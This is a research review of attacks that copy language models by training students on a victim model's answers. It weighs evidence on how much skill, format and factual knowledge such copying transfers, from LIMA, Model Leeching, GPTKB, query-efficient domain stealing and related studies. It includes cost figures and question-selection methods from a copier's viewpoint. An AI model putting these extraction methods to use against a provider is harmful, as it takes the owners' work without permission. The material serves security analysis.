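In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) shared Gudibande and colleagues' view that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining. Their superficial alignment hypothesis also holds that later training teaches the model which format to use with people. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most of these examples came from web forums and how-to articles or were written by Zhou and colleagues. Fifty came from a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, with one example per task.

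Human annotators then compared responses to 300 new prompts and rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, an earlier dataset of 52,000 examples with machine-written answers. People wrote most of LIMA's training responses, so its training wasn't extraction, but fine-tuning works the same way whoever wrote the answers.

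Annotators judge how good a response looks, and a response that looks good may be wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The GSM8K copy solved 46.5% of new word problems, while the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time.

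Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But they did not cleanly separate format from reasoning, because GPT-4o did the sorting and could put one response in several categories. On the maths test, the total number of mistakes tracked formatting mistakes (r² of 0.93) almost as closely as reasoning mistakes (0.98).

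Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity, the amount of information that someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can use those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt, training examples or extra weights stored in it but excluding standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so each measured length is an upper limit on it.

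A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the smallest of them, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. A model can therefore get a large part of its final score from very little information and still need much more for the rest. This is consistent with both LIMA's results and the objections to them.

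*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge more narrowly, as knowledge a model can gain by changing only its output layer. By that definition, maths requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores. The failure of this method on maths is therefore weak evidence that the model is missing a lot of information.

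None of these experiments isolated summarisation, and the dispute is mainly about reasoning. Both sides' results suggest that a model can pick up one fixed format quickly, and someone copying a summariser usually needs only one. Obeying any format on request seems harder. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. That was five times as much as it needed on GSM8K.

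The student's earlier training also matters. Once developers had trained SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved their scores. That training included examples from GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect. Still, a copier who starts with an instruction-trained student, as Liang and colleagues did, probably has much less to teach it.

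### Question answering with and without a passage

Some question-answering tasks are input-grounded and others are knowledge-dependent. One SQuAD question asks which organisation predicted that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought. A student can find the answer, the Woods Hole Research Center, in the passage that comes with the question. Without the passage, the student would have to recall the name.

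*Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) copied ChatGPT on the version of question answering that includes a passage. Each prompt contained the passage, the question and four rules. ChatGPT had to give only the exact answer from the text, add the sentence that contained it, use a fixed data format, and write "UNSURE" if it couldn't answer. About 100,000 prompts produced 83,335 usable answers, of which 76,130 were used for training. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50.

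The students were six older and far smaller models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. The best, RoBERTa-Large, matched the official answer exactly on 75% of questions, compared with 74% for ChatGPT. Both scored 87 out of 100 on overlap with the official answer. The weakest student was 13 points behind ChatGPT on exact matches.

The same students did about as well when Birch and colleagues trained them on SQuAD's official answers, so this result doesn't show that a large model's abilities transferred to a small one. ChatGPT mainly supplied cheap labels, which the team estimated would have cost $3,600 from a commercial labelling service. Students trained on ChatGPT's answers did pick up some of its habits, agreeing with it up to 10.5 points more often than students trained on the official ones.

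Being larger also couldn't help ChatGPT much on SQuAD, and it had no visible advantage for a copy to learn. The much smaller BERT system that Krishna and colleagues copied in 2019 had scored 90.6 on the same overlap measure. The comparison is rough, because the two teams didn't test on identical sets of questions and ChatGPT may have lost points by choosing slightly longer or shorter stretches of text.

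*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a BERT classifier for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both sentences are in the prompt. A student trained on a tenth of the victim's training inputs reached 77.9% accuracy, and one trained on half of them reached 81.9%, compared with the victim's 83.6%. Using the original dataset's labels instead of the victim's made almost no difference, and neither did access to the victim's probabilities.

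Shafran and colleagues concluded that the copier's prior knowledge matters most, and that the victim model serves mainly as a source of labels. By prior knowledge they mean access to the right kind of inputs, which differs from the student model's base ability. One method that generated its own inputs used 20 million queries to copy an image classifier. Paying people to label the original 60,000 images would have cost about $2,400, so the attack would save money only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent.

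Someone who wants to copy a summariser of news or everyday chats can usually find suitable inputs, because such texts are plentiful. Summarisers resemble classifiers less in their outputs, because a classifier's label is one of a few options, while a victim's summary also contains choices about wording and detail that the student can imitate.

### What a very small student learns from different teachers

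Chaganti (2026) tested those choices directly in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, had only 0.6 billion weights. It received a news article and had to return a summary, a list of topics and five labels for sentiment, urgency, frame, tone and depth. The whole task is input-grounded because every output depends on the article.

Chaganti used three teachers on the same 401 training articles:

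- DeepSeek-R1 8B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The student trained only on its final answers.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about the same size and answers directly.
- gpt-oss-120b is a much larger model, used through a commercial service that also generated additional training examples.

Three AI judges from other model families then marked the results for 93 new articles. They applied eight yes-or-no checks to each summary, including whether the article supported every claim, and voted on the correct labels. The figures are percentages, and those for students of the two 8-billion-weight teachers are averaged over three training runs.

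| Model | Summary checks passed | Faithful summaries | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.3 | 70 | 47.9 |
| The same, with two or three examples in the prompt | 70.2 | 83 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek teacher | 88.6 | 96 | 67.7 |
| Llama teacher | 68.8 | 96 | 67.8 |
| Student of DeepSeek | 75.1 | 73 | 55.3 |
| Student of Llama | 56.9 | 78 | 57.8 |
| Student of the 120B service | 71.0 | 66 | 66.3 |

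Training on DeepSeek's answers closed 58% of the gap in summary checks. Two or three examples in the prompt closed 43% without changing any weights, so the untrained student could already do much of what the checks required. The individual checks show where training helped:

| Check | Before | Examples in prompt | After training | DeepSeek teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
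| Right length | 69.9 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 0.92 |
| No stock opening such as "This article" | 80.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 0.91 |
| A specific takeaway | 37.6 | 36.6 | 68.5 | 89.2 | 0.60 |
| Right tone | 57.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 0.59 |
| Central point | 80.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 0.38 |
| Every claim supported | 69.9 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 95.7 | 0.12 |

The student learned to match the teacher's length and openings almost completely, but a few examples in the prompt worked just as well. Of these six checks, only the specific takeaway clearly needed training. The article supported barely more of the student's claims after training, even though the teacher was nearly always faithful and the student had the article in its prompt.

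DeepSeek was the better teacher for summaries largely because its own summaries were more specific. Its students' summaries gave a specific takeaway 68.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Llama's students, which was below the untrained model's rate. The students apparently copied each teacher's style, including Llama's vagueness.

The habit of being specific is risky when an article contains little detail. Of the summaries by DeepSeek's students, 79% were faithful on the 71 longer articles, but 55% were on the 22 articles of at most 1,200 characters. One described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", a framing absent from the article. On the short articles, Llama's students stayed at 74%, while the student of the 120B service fell to 36%. A vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong, which may be why Llama, the weaker teacher, produced more faithful students than DeepSeek.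 Chaganti treats this as a tendency because there are few short articles and the overall difference, 78% against 73%, is not statistically significant.

Neither 8-billion-weight teacher was better for labels, and the difference between their students was much smaller than the variation between runs. DeepSeek's three students ranged from 46.9% to 64.5%. The 120B service produced the best labeller, but it combined a larger teacher with extra training data and Chaganti ran it only once, so it is unclear why it did better.

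Labelling is another task that can be hard to copy even though its content is in the prompt. DeepSeek's students closed only 37% of the gap on labels. For tone, they chose the right label 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained model with examples in its prompt. The article contains the evidence for a label, but the student still has to learn how the teacher distinguishes, for example, "analytical" from "opinion". Some labels were also too rare to learn, and the judges often disagreed about which label was right, especially for depth.

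Chaganti credits the gain in summary quality to DeepSeek being a reasoning model. But the two teachers also differ in other ways, and the students were never trained on the intermediate steps, so it is safer to conclude that DeepSeek wrote more specific summaries and its students learned to do the same.

### Whether small models are as faithful as large ones

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best case for small models in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. They tested 19 general-purpose models with fewer than 4 billion weights on 2,000 news articles. The two best, Phi3-Mini and Llama3.2-3B-Ins, wrote summaries that the researchers judged comparable to those of models with about 70 billion weights. The weakest models could hardly summarise.

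That comparison rests mainly on BERTScore, with summaries by two 70-billion-class models as the references. Using these references makes sense because earlier raters had given summaries by language models an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the datasets' own reference summaries. With the new references, BERTScore also ranked models more as people did, but it still measures resemblance to the reference. In one example, Qwen2-0.5B wrongly wrote that Phil Foden scored twice in the last minute of a football match, and its summary received 66.6. A much better summary by Llama3.2-3B-Ins received 70.1.

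Huang and colleagues measured unsupported claims more directly. They had four models summarise news articles and chats, then used GPT-4o to mark every stretch of text that was inconsistent with the source. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one marked stretch. XSum is another collection of news articles.

| Model | Weights | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
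| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 55 | 52 | 56 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 22 | 30 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 17 | 30 | 25 |

The two smaller models made unsupported claims far more often on all three datasets. The exact rates are less certain, because people didn't systematically check GPT-4o's markings and the number of summaries differs between models. On SAMSum the number ranges from about 4,200 to 11,500, so the percentages can't all cover the same chats.

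Training on better examples didn't remove the difference. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on summaries in which GPT-4o had found no errors. GPT-4o then rated how consistent the models' new summaries were with the SAMSum chats on a five-point scale, giving the 1-billion-weight Llama 4.04 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 4.58. A method that also lowered the probability of unsupported words raised these scores to 4.17 and 4.75, leaving the gap about the same.

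The mistakes can be subtle. In one chat, Robert asked Pam for a store's address, but a fine-tuned model wrote in its summary that Robert would help by providing it. Both people and the address come from the prompt, but the summary gets Robert's role wrong.

*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) compares summaries by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, made up more content than larger ones, and larger models also kept to length limits better.

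Models with fewer than about 2 billion weights are therefore less faithful than larger ones, even when their summaries look similar. The best models with 3 to 4 billion weights come close to larger ones in resemblance on short news articles, but this leaves their faithfulness uncertain. The 8-billion-weight Llama made unsupported claims in 30% of its SAMSum summaries, and the student in the LoRD experiment was an older relative of that model. The student's ROUGE-L score on SAMSum nearly equalled GPT-3.5-turbo's, but that doesn't establish whether it was as faithful.

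### Long and specialised documents

These results come mostly from short texts. Xu and colleagues chose articles of 500 to 1,500 tokens, and Chaganti's articles stopped at about 4,096 characters. With a long report, a student model has many more details to confuse and a harder choice about what to leave out. The report can also take up the space available for training, as may have happened with the CNN/Daily Mail articles in the LoRD experiment.

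Tasks whose content is in the prompt can still depend partly on outside knowledge when the documents are specialised. A blood test report contains every number that its summary needs, but choosing which to mention requires knowing which are dangerous. News articles and everyday chats rarely require such knowledge, so good results on them may not carry over to medicine or law. Suitable inputs are also harder to find in specialised fields. Shafran and colleagues expect medical data to cost more to collect and label, which makes a victim model that supplies the labels more valuable to a copier.

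## Factual question answering

When a question comes without a passage, the student has to answer from its weights. The LoRD experiment provides little evidence about this, because PIQA's questions are about everyday methods and the TruthfulQA results were inconclusive. In the best-known test, from 2023, Gudibande and colleagues copied ChatGPT in two ways and compared the copies on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google that can be answered from Wikipedia.

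### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Several teams had by then trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion as students. They trained some students on broad data, the public conversations with ChatGPT, and others on targeted data, the 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions.

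The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that the two LLaMA students and ChatGPT answered correctly.

| Student | Before | After broad data | After targeted data | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed by targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | 0.36 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | 0.64 |

Both students got worse when trained on the broad data and better when trained on the targeted data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole. That conclusion fits the larger student's results, but the smaller student closed only about a third of the gap.

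Broad data also didn't improve the students' scores on MMLU's exam questions or on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, even when the data grew to 150 million tokens. Larger base models scored higher, and the researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better pretraining than from more imitation data. But size had only a modest effect on Natural Questions, where the 13-billion-weight student scored 15 after broad training, still below the 7-billion-weight model before imitation training.

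The student's score could have dropped from 17 to 10 without the student losing any facts, because Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. A student trained on ChatGPT's conversations might reply that the bird in *The Lion King* is a hornbill called Zazu, when the expected answer is just "Zazu". Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to this kind of mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. It is hard to tell how large the effect was, partly because they say in one place that the student was given three worked examples, which would have shown it the expected format, and in another that it was given none.

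### What the crowdworkers saw

Human judges rated the same students highly. Gudibande and colleagues showed 71 crowdworkers pairs of responses to 255 new prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from a student, without saying which was which. Three people rated each pair. They judged about 70% of the best student's responses to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Training on more imitation data hardly changed the ratings, but using a larger base model raised them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

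Measurements of style help to explain the ratings. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second response to the same prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's response | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
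| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. One example prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a model through rewards. Like ChatGPT, the student opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary, but its account was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly right. The researchers had left out coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check the answers, but answers to a technical question in plain English can be just as hard to check.

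### Coverage

Learning one fact rarely helps a student model with another, so the copier has to ask about each fact separately. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts that the collected answers contain.

Suppose a test could ask about any of a million facts, all equally likely. Then 6,000 different questions cover 0.6% of them. If every answer were correct, new to the student and perfectly learned, the student's score would rise by 0.6 points. The actual gains were 5 and 7 points.

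But people ask about some facts far more often than others. If $p_r$ is the probability that a question is about fact $r$, and the copier draws $n$ questions at random from the same source as the test, the expected share of test questions whose answers the copier has already collected is

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{r=1}^{N}p_r\left(1-(1-p_r)^n\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of facts. The term in brackets is the chance that fact $r$ came up at least once. With a million equally likely facts this again gives 0.6%. Now suppose instead that the second most popular fact comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The same 6,000 questions then cover about half of what the test asks. If the copier somehow knew which 6,000 facts were the most popular, they would cover 64%.

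The figure for Gudibande and colleagues' data could be anywhere between these extremes. ChatGPT wrote the questions from ten examples and probably favoured well-known films, songs and sports teams, as people do when they search. But people usually write a lot about the facts they often ask about, so those facts may well have been in the student's pretraining data. Favouring popular subjects therefore raises coverage but lowers the share of collected facts that are new to the student.

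The simple sum also doesn't account for facts that can be guessed from others. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) found that GPT models did well at filling in people's native languages, which can often be guessed from a name or nationality. The coverage argument is strongest for facts without such clues, such as the year a bridge opened.

### How much of the gain was new knowledge

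The arithmetic alone doesn't show where the 5 and 7 points came from. If a tenth of the test questions overlapped with the 6,000 pairs and the student lacked half of those facts, new knowledge could account for 5 points. Gudibande and colleagues don't report the overlap. The ten example questions came from the dataset's validation set, but ten questions could hardly change the score on a test of several thousand.

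Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an experiment that bears directly on this. They first worked out which facts a model already had. The model was PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google, and the facts came from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain. The researchers put each question to the model 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt and, for most attempts, some randomness in the output. They sorted the facts by how often the model was right:

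- **Highly known:** its most probable answer was always right.
- **Maybe known:** its most probable answer was right with some sets of examples and wrong with others.
- **Weakly known:** it was right only occasionally, when the output was random.
- **Unknown:** it was never right.

Of all the facts, 36% were unknown. One of these was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County.

They then trained copies of the model on facts from one group at a time and tested them on different facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when training stopped at the best point.

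| Training facts | All test facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

The last column supports the coverage argument. Whatever the model trained on, it almost never correctly answered a question about a different unknown fact. Even with much longer training, its accuracy on these questions was at most 3.2%.

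Yet the overall score varied by 6.1 points, from 37.5 to 43.6. Unknown facts contributed less than 0.2 points to that difference, and the rest came from facts the model already held to some degree and recalled more reliably after the right training. A gain as large as the one in the ChatGPT experiment can therefore occur with almost no new knowledge.

Gudibande and colleagues describe going through their data once. If they did the same with the 6,000 pairs, the students saw each new fact about once, which is rarely enough to learn it. Most of the gain probably came from a better answer format and better use of facts the students had already partly learned. Some probably came from common facts that appeared in both the training data and the test. This is an inference from a different model and a different set of questions. A direct test would compare the gain on facts that were in the 6,000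 pairs with the gain on facts that weren't.

### Teaching a model facts it never had

Someone copying a model could train on its answers many times. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of repeated training, using training sets that mixed known and unknown facts. The model's accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could repeat every training answer, including those for the unknown facts, but it had become worse at other questions.

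The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy on other facts fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the model had always got right before training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. After 50 passes on maybe-known facts, overall accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

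$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6. Its expected score falls to about 36.4 if it then learns the unknown half. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in the results. On questions about kinds of facts that weren't in the training data, the effects had the same direction but were less than half as large.

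The model nearly always gives some answer in this test, so lower accuracy means more false answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two earlier findings that may help explain them. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response tends to resemble the answers it learned for training examples whose answers it hadn't known. The names it learned as answers also become more probable, even in unrelated contexts. A model that has learned "Hubbard County" as the location of Benedict might then place other towns there.

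Removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the harm without reducing accuracy. But someone copying a more knowledgeable model wants the facts that the student lacks, and would have to leave those out. The training answers in this experiment were correct, so the student can learn to give false answers even when the victim's answers are right.

Fine-tuning can still add facts, since the model recalled the training answers perfectly. The side effects might be smaller if the copier mixed in ordinary text or presented each fact in many different ways. Gekhman and colleagues used one question and one short answer per fact, so they probably tested fine-tuning under the least favourable conditions.

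### How many facts the weights can hold

Even with unlimited training, a small student might not have the capacity to store every fact the victim stores. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. A fact with $D$ equally likely values needs $\log_2 D$ bits, so a fact with two possible values needs one bit and a fact with 1,000 needs about ten.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. With 67,200 possible dates, a birth date takes 16 bits. The 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers take between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each, for a total of about 47 bits per person. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but this followed from the employer and added no bits.

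The models could store about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and designs. A model with 7 billion weights would therefore hold 14 billion bits, enough to describe some 300 million of these invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, although they based this on word counts and a judgement about how much knowledge the words contain.

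Storing 2 bits per weight took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varying sentences. With 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was filler, the models' capacity for useful facts shrank by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000. Rare facts on the web appear among a great deal of other text, so real models probably hold many fewer of them than the 2-bit figure suggests.

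Other experiments give different figures because they measure different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. This is a limit on raw storage, and a model that can continue a sequence can't necessarily answer questions about it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that memorised random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per weight.

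By any of these estimates, Gudibande and colleagues' student models had enough capacity to store the answers. If each of the 6,000 answers took 16 bits, as a birth date does, together they would take 96,000 bits, while a 7-billion-weight model can store 14 billion at 2 bits per weight. Pretraining had already used part of that capacity, but the answers would need only a tiny fraction of the total.

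Light fine-tuning also has enough room for the answers. Many copiers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) added 1.15 million trainable weights to a model with 1.5 billion. These stored about 2.3 million bits of random text, over 20 times what the 6,000 answers would need. Storing that much took around 160 passes through the data, and the total was still rising when training stopped.

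The student's storage capacity matters much more when the copier wants all of the victim's facts than when they want only some of them. At 2 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight student in the LoRD experiment could hold less than a twentieth of what its much larger victim could, however many questions the copier asked. The victim may not have filled its capacity with facts, so the real gap could be smaller.

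### Collecting facts systematically

Collecting a model's facts in bulk can be cheap. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a database called GPTKB entirely from the answers of GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They wanted to study the model's factual knowledge, but someone copying the model could collect facts the same way.

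The researchers started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for three-part statements about him, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then picked out the names in its answers, and the researchers asked about each new name in the same way. MIT came up after one step, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three. The researchers stopped after ten steps, when they had asked about 5.8 million subjects and received 101 million statements about 2.9 million of them. The collection took 27 hours, and the project cost $3,500 including trial runs.

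*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with the more expensive GPT-4.1. The table compares both with 2018 estimates for building such databases in other ways, as cited in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*.

| Source of the statements | Number | Total cost | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual curation (2018 estimate) | | | $2 |
| Automatic extraction (2018 estimate) | | | 1 cent |
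| GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 0.0035 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,000 | 0.014 cents |

The statements are cheap, but their quality is uneven. Hu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether web search results supported a sample of them. They rated 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. "Plausible" covers statements that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted, so the real error rate could be well above the 8% rated implausible or false. They couldn't verify that 17% of the subjects existed. For fictional characters, the model that produced the statements sometimes added increasing numbers to a real name, which led to entries such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

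The database isn't a complete copy of the model's knowledge either. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that it came from a single run, in English only, with one starting subject and a limit set by the researchers. The prompt also suggested how many statements to give based on how famous the subject was. About 860,000 subjects had exactly ten statements, so the counts probably reflect that suggestion as well as what the model knew. A later version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), has 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects and is designed to separate different subjects with the same name during collection.

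Training a student on all this would cost much more than collecting it. If each of the 101 million statements takes 15 tokens, training would take about 150 billion tokens with 100 exposures per statement, the number at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per weight. With 1,000 exposures it would take 1.5 trillion, about a tenth of the 15 trillion that Morris and colleagues give for the entire pretraining of a recent 8-billion-weight model. Training of that length is closer to pretraining than to the fine-tuning that copiers normally do. The student should have room for the facts, since at 16 bits each they would take up 1.6 billion bits, a tenth of an 8-billion-weight model's capacity at 2 bits per weight.

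### Copying expertise with 500 questions

Li, Yuan and colleagues presented a much smaller attempt in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their method picks its own questions about a specialised field and needs only 500 of them.

The method starts with general prompts and collects the technical terms in the victim's answers. For each term, it requests a definition, the main types, the function and the larger whole that the term belongs to. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the last two are its effects on the body and the broader condition it is part of. The method then always chooses the question on which the student's answer looks least certain. If the student's answer differs too much from the victim's, the method prompts the victim to explain the mistake.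 If the victim's answer covers several topics, the method prompts it about each one separately.

In the paper's results, the victim was GPT-4.1, and the students were Llama-3.1 8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Victim | Llama before | Llama after | Share of gap closed | Gemma before | Gemma after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
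| MedQA (medical exams) | 75.5 | 49.0 | 62.0 | 0.49 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 0.41 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 80.1 | 55.3 | 74.9 | 0.79 | 54.6 | 67.3 | 0.50 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 64.9 | 24.7 | 43.1 | 0.46 | 20.8 | 44.5 | 0.54 |
| FOMC (central bank texts) | 67.1 | 41.0 | 54.0 | 0.50 | 49.8 | 54.2 | 0.25 |
| HeadLine (financial headlines) | 88.3 | 78.7 | 83.9 | 0.54 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 0.28 |
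| FPB (tone of financial news) | 73.0 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 0.41 | 41.9 | 68.5 | 0.86 |

The Llama student's 13-point gain on MedQA seems to have come much more from practice at answering questions in the field than from the particular facts in the answers, so it probably doesn't contradict the coverage argument. The 500 answers can't contain much of medicine, and the student had already reached 59.5% after 30% of the questions, so about 150 answers produced 10.5 of the 13 points. When Li and colleagues replaced their method with 500 ordinary questions from public medical and financial tests, the student still reached 58.1%.

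Several of the tests also require little recall. In FPB, the model labels a phrase from the financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and the phrase is in the prompt. Gemma gained 26.6 points there, more than on any other test. It probably learned how the labels are applied, or just to answer with one. Li and colleagues note that they used classification-style tasks, which can't represent longer answers or reasoning in a field. A better test of copied knowledge would use open-ended factual questions that the student never answers correctly before training.

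### Factual recall since 2023

Developers now train many small models partly on text written by larger models, and they use far more of it than Gudibande and colleagues did. If this training passed on facts as well as it passes on skills, a small model from 2026 should recall more facts than one of the same size from 2023.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for such an improvement. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions, from easy ones to ones about obscure researchers and places, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous cases. Among 100 models with public weights, released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month. Statistically, that can't be told apart from no change. Scores that developers published for other tests give a useful comparison:

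| Test | What it mainly requires | Number of models | Gain per month at the same size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of short facts | 10 | 0.03 |

New small models have improved quickly at science problems but hardly at all at recalling isolated facts. Recall improved with size, by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. At that rate, a model with 175 billion weights would score about 21 points higher than one with 8 billion. Letting a model write out intermediate steps before its answer added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions, as expected if the steps help a model find a fact it already has but can't supply one it lacks.

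These figures have limitations. Li's comparison doesn't separate models trained heavily on a larger model's output from other models. Li also dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one didn't, which makes size look more important than it is. Outside readers found a scoring error in an earlier version, and an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text. The SimpleQA trend agrees with Li's results and doesn't depend on Li's questions, but it is based on only ten models.

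Li's results also suggest that a fact can be uncommon even when its subject is famous. Among things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. People mention a famous bridge far more often than they mention its opening year, so a copier who asks about famous subjects will still collect many facts that appeared rarely in the student's training data.

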